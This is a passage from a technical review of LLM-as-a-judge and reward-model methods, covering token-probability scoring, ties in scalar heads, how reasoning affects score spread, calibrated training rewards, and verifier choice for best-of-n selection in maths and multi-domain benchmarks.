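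For the first three judges, the expected rating was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the written one. The judges wrote feedback before the written rating but had to give the other two verdicts in a single token, so the difference isn't purely an effect of the readout. A cleaner comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also favoured the average, which suggests that the readout accounts for at least part of the gain.

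The expected rating also improved the ranking of longer lists, which more closely resemble the lists ranked in best-of-n. Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the judges' rankings with those of GPT-5 mini. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the rank correlation rose from 0.30 for written ratings to 0.45 for expected ratings. With Selene-1, a model trained for judging, it rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

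With Qwen3 14B, however, it fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so the expected rating tended to rank better answers lower. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the problem to poorly calibrated output probabilities, but tokenization may be a simpler cause. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a judge about to write "10" puts its probability on the token "1". A formula that reads only the next token would then treat the best rating as one of the worst. This would also explain why the three Qwen judges did badly while the judges based on Llama and Phi-4 did well. Whatever the cause, a token-probability score can have a very fine scale and still be much worse than the written score.

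Probes avoid this problem because they don't use the output tokens. A probe worked even for Prometheus, an older judge model that failed to follow the single-token prompts. A linear probe is in effect a small scalar head on a judge with fixed weights, so a judge that gives coarse written scores may still hold finer information about quality. But the result depends on the probe's training data. In the test with 22 models, probes trained on preference pairs from the same dataset as the test prompts reached correlations of 0.36 to 0.46. For Phi-4, a probe trained on pairs of answers from strong and weak models reached 0.33, below the 0.38 for the model's written ratings.

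The "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 even though the judges had not reasoned first, so extreme scores alone don't show that a judge reasoned. Extreme scores can still be fine enough to separate answers. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9998 are almost the same, but they rank one answer above the other, and their log-odds are 6.9 and 8.5. This is why the "yes" probability could order pairs about as well as a written 10-point rating, or slightly better for some judges, while its correlation with human and GPT-4 ratings was often lower. For Phi-4, that correlation averaged 0.52, compared with 0.59 for both written and expected ratings.

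The answers stay in order only if the software stores their probabilities with enough digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so both probabilities would round to 1 and the answers would tie.

### Scalar heads rarely tie, even when they should

A scalar head outputs a real number, so two different answers almost never get exactly the same score. Numerical precision limits its resolution. In bfloat16, for instance, possible scores between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, which is still far finer than the multiples of five that judges usually write.

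The effective number of levels helps little here because it doesn't show whether small differences between scores reflect differences in quality. If every answer in a pool has a different score, it equals the number of answers, even when the scores are random.

The Ties part of RewardBench 2, which has 102 prompts, tests this. Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and they compare the gap between right and wrong answers with the spread among the right ones. Suppose a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a scalar reward model gives "red" 3.1, "green" 2.6, "indigo" 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.2. The order is correct, but the gap between "indigo" and "brown" is only 0.3, much smaller than the 1.6 spread among the right answers.

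A coarse judge has an advantage on this test because it can get full marks with only two ratings, such as 10 for every right answer and 2 for every wrong one. Some prompts have more than 20 answers, so the evaluation code from Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark, makes judges rate each answer separately. On the other parts of the benchmark, a judge can see all four answers together and choose the best. When Malik and colleagues instead asked judges to rate each of those answers separately from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several of the four the same rating.

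The Ties scores of the two families overlap almost completely. Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, the six judges scored between 67.2 and 90.6, and the other 15 reward models between 67.4 and 88.9. The two best were versions of LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI, but they are also among the largest models on the list. The version built on Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.6, while two scalar reward models built on models of the same family and size scored 88.3 and 86.2. With only 102 prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

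Training made a larger difference than the score format. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models on Qwen 2.5 7B with two sets of preference data. The best model trained on one set scored 62.4 on Ties, the best trained on the other scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6. The starting model mattered too. When trained on both sets, a reward model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 76.4.

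*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of judges that follow written criteria, leaves out RewardBench 2's Ties prompts because they don't fit its set-up. Its averages therefore cover five parts of the benchmark, and comparing them directly with the official six-part averages would be misleading.

Style and familiarity explain some of the fine distinctions that scalar heads make. Malik and colleagues had scalar reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. Since they all ranked the same answers, differences in quality can't explain this. Earlier research had found a similar preference in judges, so the bias isn't unique to scalar heads.

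In best-of-n, an arbitrary order among equally good answers does no harm, because the user would otherwise choose one of them at random. But when a scalar head's bias toward a certain style outweighs a small but real difference in quality, it will pick the worse answer every time. If a coarse judge ties the two answers, a random choice between them will pick the better one half the time.

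## Does reasoning before the verdict narrow scores or push them to the extremes?

When a judge gives its rating at once, its uncertainty appears in the probabilities of the rating tokens, where a user can read it. When a judge reasons first, the trace it happens to sample settles much of that uncertainty before the rating token. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, shows where the spread goes. For a rating S and a trace T,

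Var(S) = E[Var(S | T)] + Var(E[S | T])

The left side is the variance of the rating over all the runs a judge might make. E[Var(S | T)] is the average variance within a trace, and Var(E[S | T]) is the variance of the average rating across traces. A single run gives the token probabilities after only one trace, so it can't be used to measure the variance between traces. Sharpening shrinks the within-trace term, but the total stays the same if the between-trace term grows by as much.

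For Answer B to Tim's problem, the traces ended with a "yes" probability of 0.02 three times in four and 0.98 otherwise, for an average of 0.26. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the total variance of the verdict is 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.192. The variance within each trace is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.020, so about 90% of the total variance comes from differences between traces.

Suppose a judge rates two answers to another prompt, and every trace ends in a near-certain rating. Answer A gets a 7 in 60% of traces and an 8 in 40%. Answer B gets each rating in half of its traces. The averages are 7.4 and 7.5, so B is slightly ahead. But with one trace per answer, B gets the higher rating only 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), A does 20% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time. If a coin flip settles ties, B wins 55% of the time.

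A judge that put the same probabilities on 7 and 8 without reasoning would give expected ratings of 7.4 for A and 7.5 for B from one call per answer, and B would win every time. A user has to average many traces to recover that order from them. With n traces per answer, the gap between the two averages has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √((0.24 + 0.25)/n), or 0.7/√n. At n = 49, the standard deviation is also 0.1, and B has the higher average about 84% of the time. Reaching 98% takes about 196 traces per answer.

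This comparison assumes that reasoning doesn't change the judge's overall distribution, but it often does. In the example of Tim's Answer B, which is wrong, reasoning lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to an average of 0.26. Reasoning can help a judge catch a serious error even when it hides a small difference between two good answers.

Averaging also treats all disagreement between runs as noise, as Lail (2026) points out in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. Some of it may reflect real disagreement among people, and a judge can badly misjudge how much people disagree. Lail asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict how 100 annotators had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The model's errors were about three times as large as the difference between two random halves of the annotators, yet its stated confidence averaged more than 90 out of 100.

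### Prompted judges with and without reasoning

*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that reasoning also concentrates a model's output probabilities on tasks other than judging, including multiple-choice maths and yes/no questions. These tasks have one right answer, so once a model has found it, little probability should remain on the others. When a model rates a decent essay, however, a 7 and an 8 may both be defensible.

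The main evidence on judges comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi's *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, which tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench. Each judge rated answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a short explanation. The judges generated explanations with greedy decoding, so each answer had a single trace. For accuracy, a judge scored 1 if it rated the preferred answer higher and 0.5 if it rated the two equally.

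The table shows how reasoning affected the ratings of two of the judges on RewardBench. The standard deviation is that of the rating probabilities in one run, with the 1–9 scale rescaled to 0–1.

| | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Written ratings tied, 1–9 scale | 13% | 17% | 27% | 35% |
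| Written ratings tied, 1–99 scale | 9% | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Accuracy of expected rating on the pairs tied on the 1–9 scale | 64% | 72% | 60% | 69% |

With reasoning, GPT-4o's standard deviation fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the 1–9 scale. Reasoning narrowed the distribution in all 12 comparisons, which also covered MT-Bench and two formats that show the judge both answers.

Yet the judges tied fewer pairs after reasoning. Each answer's distribution was narrower, but the two answers in a pair had the same most likely rating less often. GPT-4o's expected rating became worse at breaking the ties that remained, as the last row of the table shows. It picked the better answer in 72% of the pairs that the written ratings tied without reasoning, but in only 64% of those they tied with reasoning.

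If sharpening does harm, it should make the expected rating worse more than the written one, because the expected rating depends on the whole distribution. RewardBench accuracies fit this prediction.

| Judge | Written rating, reasoning | Written rating, no reasoning | Expected rating, reasoning | Expected rating, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
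| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points for written ratings and 6.5 for expected ratings. The expected rating was better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, counting each part of RewardBench separately and including MT-Bench and a format in which the judge rates both answers together. These cases share judges and prompts, so they are far from 40 independent tests. The same experiment produced the expected rating's lead over the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

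Nearly all of the harm fell on the three small judges. Sharpening may not be the only cause, because a small model can also write a mistaken explanation and then follow it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on the 1–9 scale, but on a 1–99 scale it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 86.1% for written ratings and from 86.7% to 87.4% for expected ratings. On MT-Bench, reasoning also improved both kinds of GPT-4o rating on the 1–99 scale. Llama's expected ratings were still better without reasoning.

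Small judges were more accurate with reasoning when they had to pick the better of two answers instead of rating them. Without it, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing answers directly is harder than rating them, so reasoning helps a small model more than the lost spread hurts it. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) and slightly worse on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%).

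Two later comparisons favour reasoning, but they measure consistency, not spread. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Qwen3-4B judged the same RewardBench pairs with its thinking mode on and off. When the test introduced a bias towards longer answers, its consistency averaged 83.5 with thinking and 73.9 without. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges give verdicts without the usual explanation, and most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models held steady or improved slightly. These results don't contradict the narrowing, because a judge can become more consistent while its token probabilities lose detail.

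### Judges trained to reason

Wang, Zhang and Choi elicited reasoning from their judges by prompting alone, with one prompt for each format, and didn't average over traces. Judges trained by reinforcement learning write much longer traces and may behave differently. No one appears to have repeated the measurements of spread, with and without reasoning, on the reasoning models of 2026. The collapse of preference-token probabilities in *RRC* is consistent with their results but doesn't replicate them.

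*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It compares DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model predicted the share of annotators who would apply a label, for example that a post is hate speech or that one chatbot answer is more helpful than another.

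On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models' predictions were better than the ordinary chat models' in only 18% of the paired comparisons. On a random sample of items, most of which were less divisive, they were better in 62%. Making the reasoning models think for longer didn't reliably help, but prompting the ordinary chat models to reason improved their predictions on divisive items in 70% of comparisons. The R1 models' training therefore seems a more likely cause of their poor results on divisive items than reasoning itself.

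These results don't show how reasoning affects the probabilities of rating tokens, because a model that writes "60% of annotators would say yes" may put nearly all its probability on the token "60" even though the 60% estimate expresses doubt about the label. The prompts also included an instruction to consider why people might disagree, whereas an ordinary judging prompt calls for a single verdict. This may be why prompted reasoning helped here but hurt the small judges in the earlier experiment.

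Ni and colleagues also had a model choose a label ten times and used the frequencies to predict how people's labels would split. On the divisive items, the prediction was more accurate in 98% of comparisons when the model stated a percentage instead, so disagreement between a model's samples was evidently a poor estimate of disagreement between people.

### Ties and clusters across answers

A judge could give a narrow distribution in every run and still spread its ratings evenly over the scale across answers. Narrow runs therefore don't imply more ties or bimodality, where scores cluster near the top and bottom of the scale. Narrowing has been the easiest of these effects to establish, at least for prompted judges, while most measurements of ties show fewer of them with reasoning.

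Training can reduce ties further. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. Their pointwise judge reasons about one answer and writes a score from 0 to 10. During training, it scored the two answers in a pair separately and received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. A tie doesn't meet that condition, so the reward discourages ties.

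Training lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's tie rate from 25.1% to 9.4% on PPE Correctness, a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and from 26.9% to 8.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. The share of pairs in which the better answer scored strictly higher rose by about 11 points on both. If each tie counts as half right, the gains shrink to about 3 points on PPE Correctness and 2 on JudgeBench. Most of the apparent improvement came from replacing ties with distinctions that were not much better than chance. The 70-billion-parameter judge was more accurate but tied more often, in 13.7% of pairs on PPE Correctness and 16.6% on JudgeBench.

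Whitehouse and colleagues also published histograms of scores, including those from a version of the judge that saw both answers, reasoned about them together and then scored each. Its scores clustered around a few values, with larger gaps between the better and the worse answer than in the pointwise version. Both versions reason and both were trained to put two scores in the correct order, so reasoning can't explain the difference. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute it to contrasting two answers directly in one prompt.

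Other score histograms vary by model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges, open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI, used a broad part of the scale, while judges built on Qwen models gave most solutions a score near 10. This ceiling effect makes the solutions harder to tell apart, but it doesn't split the scores into high and low clusters.

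Bimodal scores also occur without a reasoning judge. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored many answers to the same school maths problem with each of three reward models and found that the scores formed two overlapping bell curves. The paper tentatively attributes this to Bradley-Terry training, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. A simpler explanation is that some answers were right and others wrong. Human ratings can also cluster at the extremes. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, and over 85% of their ratings were a 1 or a 5.

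It is therefore still unclear whether reasoning makes scores across answers more or less bimodal. A researcher could isolate the effect by having one judge score the same pool of answers with and without reasoning, then comparing the histograms for each prompt. A histogram that pools easy and hard prompts could have two peaks only because the prompts differ.

### What the training rewards

Whether a trained judge expresses doubt depends heavily on its reward. A +1/−1 reward for the verdict, as in *RM-R1*, favours certainty even where labellers disagree. A strictly proper scoring rule removes this incentive. It gives the highest average reward only to a judge whose probabilities match the real ones. One such rule is the Brier score, written here so that higher is better:

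J(u, y) = 2u_y − Σ u_k²

Here u_k is the probability the judge gives to option k, and y is the correct option. The term 2u_y rewards probability on the correct option, and the squared terms penalize concentrating probability on a few options.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score in Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO). The model writes four traces for a question. After each trace, PRDO reads the model's probabilities for the possible answers and adjusts the model's weights to improve their Brier score. A penalty keeps the traces similar to those the starting model would write.

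An important choice is whether to score each trace separately or score their average, which Gao and colleagues call the mixture. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A. The table gives the average reward for three ways a judge could behave.

| Probability of A after a trace | Reward for the correct verdict (+1/−1) | Brier score of each trace | Brier score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 in every trace | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
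| 1 in 70% of traces, 0 in the rest | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 1 in every trace | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The verdict reward is highest for a judge that is always certain. The mixture score doesn't distinguish a judge that expresses the right amount of doubt in every trace from one whose traces are all certain but disagree. Only the per-trace score favours the first row alone. The reason is an identity closely related to the law of total variance:

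score of the mixture = average score of the traces + average squared distance of the traces from the mixture

In the middle row, this is 0.58 = 0.16 + 0.42. The mixture objective rewards the judge for disagreement between traces, which a user who samples only one trace never sees.

The experiments used four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, mostly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The models answered questions there rather than rating answers. After GRPO training with a reward for correct answers, they gave at least 0.99 probability to 61–69% of their wrong answers. After training with the Brier score, they did so for 0.3–1.2%.

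Training with PRDO improved the ranking of the confidences as well as their level. If a user accepts the most confident answers first and stops when 20% of the accepted ones are wrong, models trained with PRDO can answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions. Gao and colleagues rescaled every model's probabilities before this comparison, so the advantage wasn't just due to overall confidence. The better ranking is the more useful result for a reward model, because rescaling can fix the average confidence but leaves a bad ranking largely unchanged.

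Besides using a different reward from GRPO, PRDO adjusts the answer probabilities directly. To check whether that explained the gain, Gao and colleagues removed only the squared terms from the Brier score, which leaves the average +1/−1 reward. Models trained this way were just as accurate, but they became overconfident, and their confidence scores were worse for ranking errors in three of four comparisons.

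In three of four comparisons, training that scored each trace separately gave better probabilities after a single trace than training that scored the mixture. It also gave better averages over four traces in all four comparisons, although the mixture objective trains that average directly. On a dataset with 100 human labels per item, the per-trace objective made different traces end in nearly the same distribution, which was closer to the human one. In terms of the variance formula, per-trace training moved variance from between the traces back to the answer token.

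Models trained on traces from the frozen starting model did about as well as models trained on their own traces, so the gain didn't come from better reasoning. If every trace leads to the same probabilities, the trace may also contribute little to the verdict. That would be a drawback on problems such as Tim's, where a trace can reveal the error.

The one task that resembled judging gave mixed results. Two Qwen3 models judged whether a proposed answer to a school maths problem was correct. The smaller model ranked its own errors better with PRDO than with GRPO, but its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The larger model showed no clear difference on either measure, and its probabilities again crowded towards 0 and 1 under the Brier score. A logarithmic score, which is also proper but penalises confident errors more heavily, reduced the crowding. Each problem had only one proposed answer, so the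 test doesn't show whether the method would help choose among several.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) applied a logarithmic score to written ratings. Its Explanatory Verifier, trained from Qwen3-8B, reads two solutions to a maths or coding problem, reasons about them and rates each from 0 to 10. The solutions are labelled only as correct or incorrect. The reward function converts a rating v to a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v, then returns log p if the solution is correct and log(1 − p) if it is wrong.

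Suppose solutions of a certain kind are correct 70% of the time. A rating of 10 gives an average reward of −0.76, a 5 gives −0.69, and a 7.5 gives −0.61, the highest possible. This rewards the verifier for using the middle of the scale. But because p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the best rating is somewhat more extreme than the true probability, and any solution with at least a 90% chance of being correct should get a 10. The formula keeps training stable but reduces resolution among the top-rated solutions, where best-of-n selection needs it most.

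Garg and colleagues chose this reward because they believe squared error often drives ratings to the extremes. In theory it shouldn't, because for the same solutions a rating of 7 gives an average squared error of 21, while a 10 gives 30. The problem would have to arise during training. The crowding under the Brier score in Gao and colleagues' verification task suggests that it can.

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a judge, using a reward that gave it an incentive to express doubt. Before training, it gave most solutions a 10, and about half of the solutions were correct whatever their rating. After training, solutions with higher ratings were more often correct. The written ratings also became finer and covered more of the scale, even though the judge still reasoned first.

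The same reward can also make ratings coarse. When Garg and colleagues added coding problems, the verifier began to run out of tokens before finishing its reasoning, and its ratings bunched around 5, the safest rating when a judge can't tell whether a solution is right. To counter this, they doubled the token limit to 16,384, removed the hardest problems and added a bonus for varied outputs.

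## Which kind of verifier picks correct solutions best in mathematics and other checkable tasks?

In mathematics and other tasks with known answers, a good selection method often picks a correct solution. Researchers usually call the reward models for these tasks verifiers. The standard baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the n solutions and needs no verifier.

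In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers built on Google's small Gemma models, which are now several generations old. A judge that answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning, and was scored by its probability of "Yes", did about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better, so changing the score format alone achieved little. Adding reasoning helped more. On college mathematics questions, the language model solved 47.6% in one attempt, and using the scalar verifier to pick the best of 32 solutions raised this to 53.0%. The reasoning judge could beat that figure with one reasoning trace per solution, and it reached 56.1% when its scores were averaged over 32 traces.

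On school problems, averaging over two traces also selected solutions better than using a single trace written with greedy decoding, and more traces helped further. Averaging cancels some of the mistakes in individual traces and gives a finer score, but the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

Part of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from training. The scalar verifier learned only from right-or-wrong labels, whereas the reasoning judge also learned from written explanations. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote these explanations with access to a reference solution, and training on explanations written without one produced a clearly worse judge. The judge was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved its verdicts. It also used far more computation, generating 32 traces for each of 32 solutions, or 1,024 per problem, while the scalar verifier made only one pass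 per solution.

### Heimdall, a large reasoning verifier

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter verifier of the same name by reinforcement learning, with the same +1/−1 reward for verdicts as *RM-R1*. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, reasons at length, and writes 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Shi and Jin left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because such problems can teach a verifier to judge the problem's difficulty instead of the solution.

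Training raised the accuracy of single verdicts from 62.5% to 94.5% on solutions to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Shi and Jin also used that set to choose the final version of the model, so AIME 2025 is a less biased test. The majority verdict, taken over many verdicts, was right about 96% of the time on AIME 2025.

A single verdict of 0 or 1 runs into the yes/no ceiling on best-of-n, but an average over 16 verdicts has 17 possible values. Shi and Jin make the score finer still by pooling the verdicts on all solutions that reach the same final answer. Their method, pessimistic verification, picks the answer a with the highest value of

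r(a) − α · ln(NM) / (N_a M + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions, M the number of verdicts on each, N_a the number of solutions that end in answer a, and r(a) the share of positive verdicts on those solutions. The second term penalizes rare answers, with α setting the strength of the penalty, so an answer that only one solution reached is less likely to win because of one lucky verdict.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which wrote the solutions, solved 54.2% of AIME 2025 in a single attempt, and majority voting levelled off at 70%. With 256 solutions per problem and 64 Heimdall verdicts on each, pessimistic verification reached 83.3%. Picking a correct solution whenever one existed would have reached 93.3%. On four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct. Shi and Jin report that Heimdall found it on one of the four, which a majority vote would have been very unlikely to do. But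 the method needed 16,384 verification traces per problem.

### A small scalar verifier with the same solver

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, asked whether such a verifier is worth the compute it uses. They added a scalar head to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss to score correct solutions above wrong ones. They then used it to choose among solutions from the 32-billion-parameter model that Shi and Jin had used.

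The scalar verifier selected solutions in three ways. Plain best-of-n takes the solution with the highest score. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and takes the answer with the largest total. The third method is pessimistic verification, with the average scalar score replacing the share of positive verdicts. The last two are hybrids that combine the scores with the vote.

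An invented example with eight solutions shows how the methods can disagree. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.5 · ln 8 / (number of solutions + 1) from the average score, as Montgomery and colleagues do.

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 0.60 each | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| 82 | 2 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

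Best-of-n picks 15, the majority vote and the weighted vote pick 70, and pessimistic verification picks 82.

The real results, with 32 solutions per problem, were as follows. LiveBench Math is another mathematics benchmark.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Scalar verifier, best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
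| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The scalar verifier alone lost to majority voting on all three mathematics sets, but a hybrid of the two beat voting on all four sets. The published margins of error on AIME 2025, 0.5 or 0.6 points, cover the random choice of 32 solutions from a fixed pool but not the choice of problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the hybrid's 2.5-point lead over voting there amounts to less than one problem. The hybrid's lead across all four sets is better evidence than the size of its lead on any one set.

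### Why best-of-n falls behind voting as n grows

As n grows, mistakes among the highest scores do more harm to best-of-n. Voting depends on the whole pool of solutions and becomes more stable as n grows.

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, and the verifier gives its highest scores to 2% of the correct solutions and 4% of the wrong ones. With four solutions, the chance that any gets such a score is only 11%, so the flaw rarely matters. With 128, the chance is 97%, and a solution picked from that top group is correct only 43% of the time. A majority vote over the same 128 solutions would almost always be right.

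Montgomery and colleagues observed this pattern on AIME. Best-of-n was only slightly worse than voting when n was small, but it soon stopped improving and even declined, while the hybrids kept gaining. This happened because the verifier makes too many mistakes among the solutions it scores highest. Coarse scoring can't be the reason, since a scalar head almost never gives ties.

By contrast, if a wrong answer is the most common one, a larger pool makes voting more likely to settle on it. A hybrid of voting and verifier scoring can overrule the majority, but only if the verifier's scores favour the rarer answer strongly enough.

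### What the same budget buys

To compare their verifier with Heimdall fairly, Montgomery and colleagues counted the compute used to write the solutions as well as to check them. They measured it in FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations) and in time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| For 32 solutions to one AIME 2025 problem | Writing them | Checking with the scalar verifier | Checking with Heimdall |
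|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ (one trace each) |
| Time | 1,434 s | 1.66 s | 3,424 s (two traces each) |

Generating one Heimdall trace per solution took about 76 times as many operations as running the scalar verifier, and more operations than writing the solution. Generating two traces per solution took over 2,000 times as long as running the scalar verifier. Generating a trace is slow because the model produces it token by token, whereas a scalar verifier reads the whole solution in one pass.

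Heimdall made the most efficient use of compute with two traces per solution, but the scalar hybrids still performed better at any budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 22.5 minutes per problem. That budget is enough to generate and score about 34 solutions with a scalar hybrid, or to generate about nine and have Heimdall check each twice. Below this threshold, more solutions help more than better checks, because no verifier can pick a correct solution that isn't in the pool. Above it, extra solutions help less, and Heimdall performs better because its checks are more accurate. With only one trace per solution, Heimdall did not match the hybrids within the 128 solutions tested.

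The largest lead that Montgomery and colleagues report for the hybrids, 15.3 points, depends heavily on the exact budget. It occurs at 13.8 minutes of chip time, which is only enough to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice, so there are no alternatives to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, which is enough to write and check four solutions, the lead falls to 2.8 points.

Computation therefore explains why the small scalar verifier wins on a limited budget. The two verifiers differ about twentyfold in size and also differ in training, so the experiment can't show whether a scalar head is better or worse than a reasoning judge of the same size. The threshold will also depend on the length of the traces and the difficulty of the problems. Montgomery and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Singhi and colleagues, in which reasoning verifiers needed up to eight times as much computation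 as majority voting to match it.

### Four kinds of verifier in 14 subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, made a closer comparison by building scalar and generative verifiers on the same base model. They trained an outcome version of each, which judges the whole solution, and a process version, which judges it step by step. The scalar process model scores a solution by its worst step. The generative process model checks the steps until it finds an error, then states whether the solution is correct. Both generative models reason first, and their score is the average probability of "Yes" over ten traces.

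The main test was MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects include law, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and a single attempt was correct 50.3% of the time on average. The verifiers in the table have 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Checking time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, whole solution | 63.9% | 70.0% | 0.0571 s |
| Scalar, step by step | 61.5% | 65.6% | 0.0005 s |
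| Scalar, whole solution | 61.5% | 65.4% | 0.0005 s |
| Generative, step by step | 59.1% | 64.3% | 0.0306 s |
| Majority vote | 54.2% | 57.2% | none |

The generative model that judged whole solutions was the best. It picked more accurately from eight solutions (67.8%) than either scalar model did from 16. It also led overall when other language models wrote the solutions and when Lee and colleagues built the verifiers on other base models. Unlike in the AIME experiments, plain best-of-n beat majority voting whichever verifier was used.

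The generative verifier leads because it is more accurate, but reasoning may not be the only cause of that accuracy. The generative verifier learned from about 172,000 traces by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, whereas the scalar verifiers learned only from labels. The experiment also had no generative verifier without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the score format. The comparison gives each verifier the same number of solutions but not the same amount of computation, and the best verifier took over 100 times as long per solution as the scalar ones.

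In mathematics, by contrast, both generative models beat both scalar ones. The generative outcome model, which judges whole solutions, was slightly ahead of the generative process model, and the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model. Across the 14 subjects, the generative process model was last.

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for its fall. The first is that the verifier's mistakes accumulate over the steps. If a verifier correctly approves 97% of good steps and its errors are independent, it will approve every step of a flawless 20-step solution only 54% of the time. The second is that step-by-step checking penalizes solutions that contain an error but later correct it. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, and all the process models did badly on these.

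They also prove that the error of a step-by-step score grows with the number of steps, while the error of a whole-solution score stays within a fixed limit. The claim about the fixed limit is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes that the random part of the error doesn't grow with length. Their measurements offer better support, since the process models lost much more accuracy than the outcome models as solutions became longer.

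The other explanation concerns the training data. People labelled the solution steps in mathematics, but a language model labelled those in the other subjects and made mistakes. The training set for the generative process model kept only traces that agreed with these step labels, which removed many long solutions. The model gained least over majority voting in the subjects where this filter had changed the mix of solution lengths most. Selection didn't improve when Lee and colleagues corrected labels with a stronger model or loosened the filter, but neither change restored the original mix of lengths, so the explanation remains plausible but unconfirmed.

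### Choosing by direct comparison

A verifier can compare solutions in pairs instead of scoring each one. *Reward Reasoning Model* tests this with a knockout tournament, giving every reward model the same 32 answers per question. The scalar model in the table is Skywork-Reward, with 27 billion parameters.

| Reward model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, scalar | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% |
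| Reasoning judge, 7B | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
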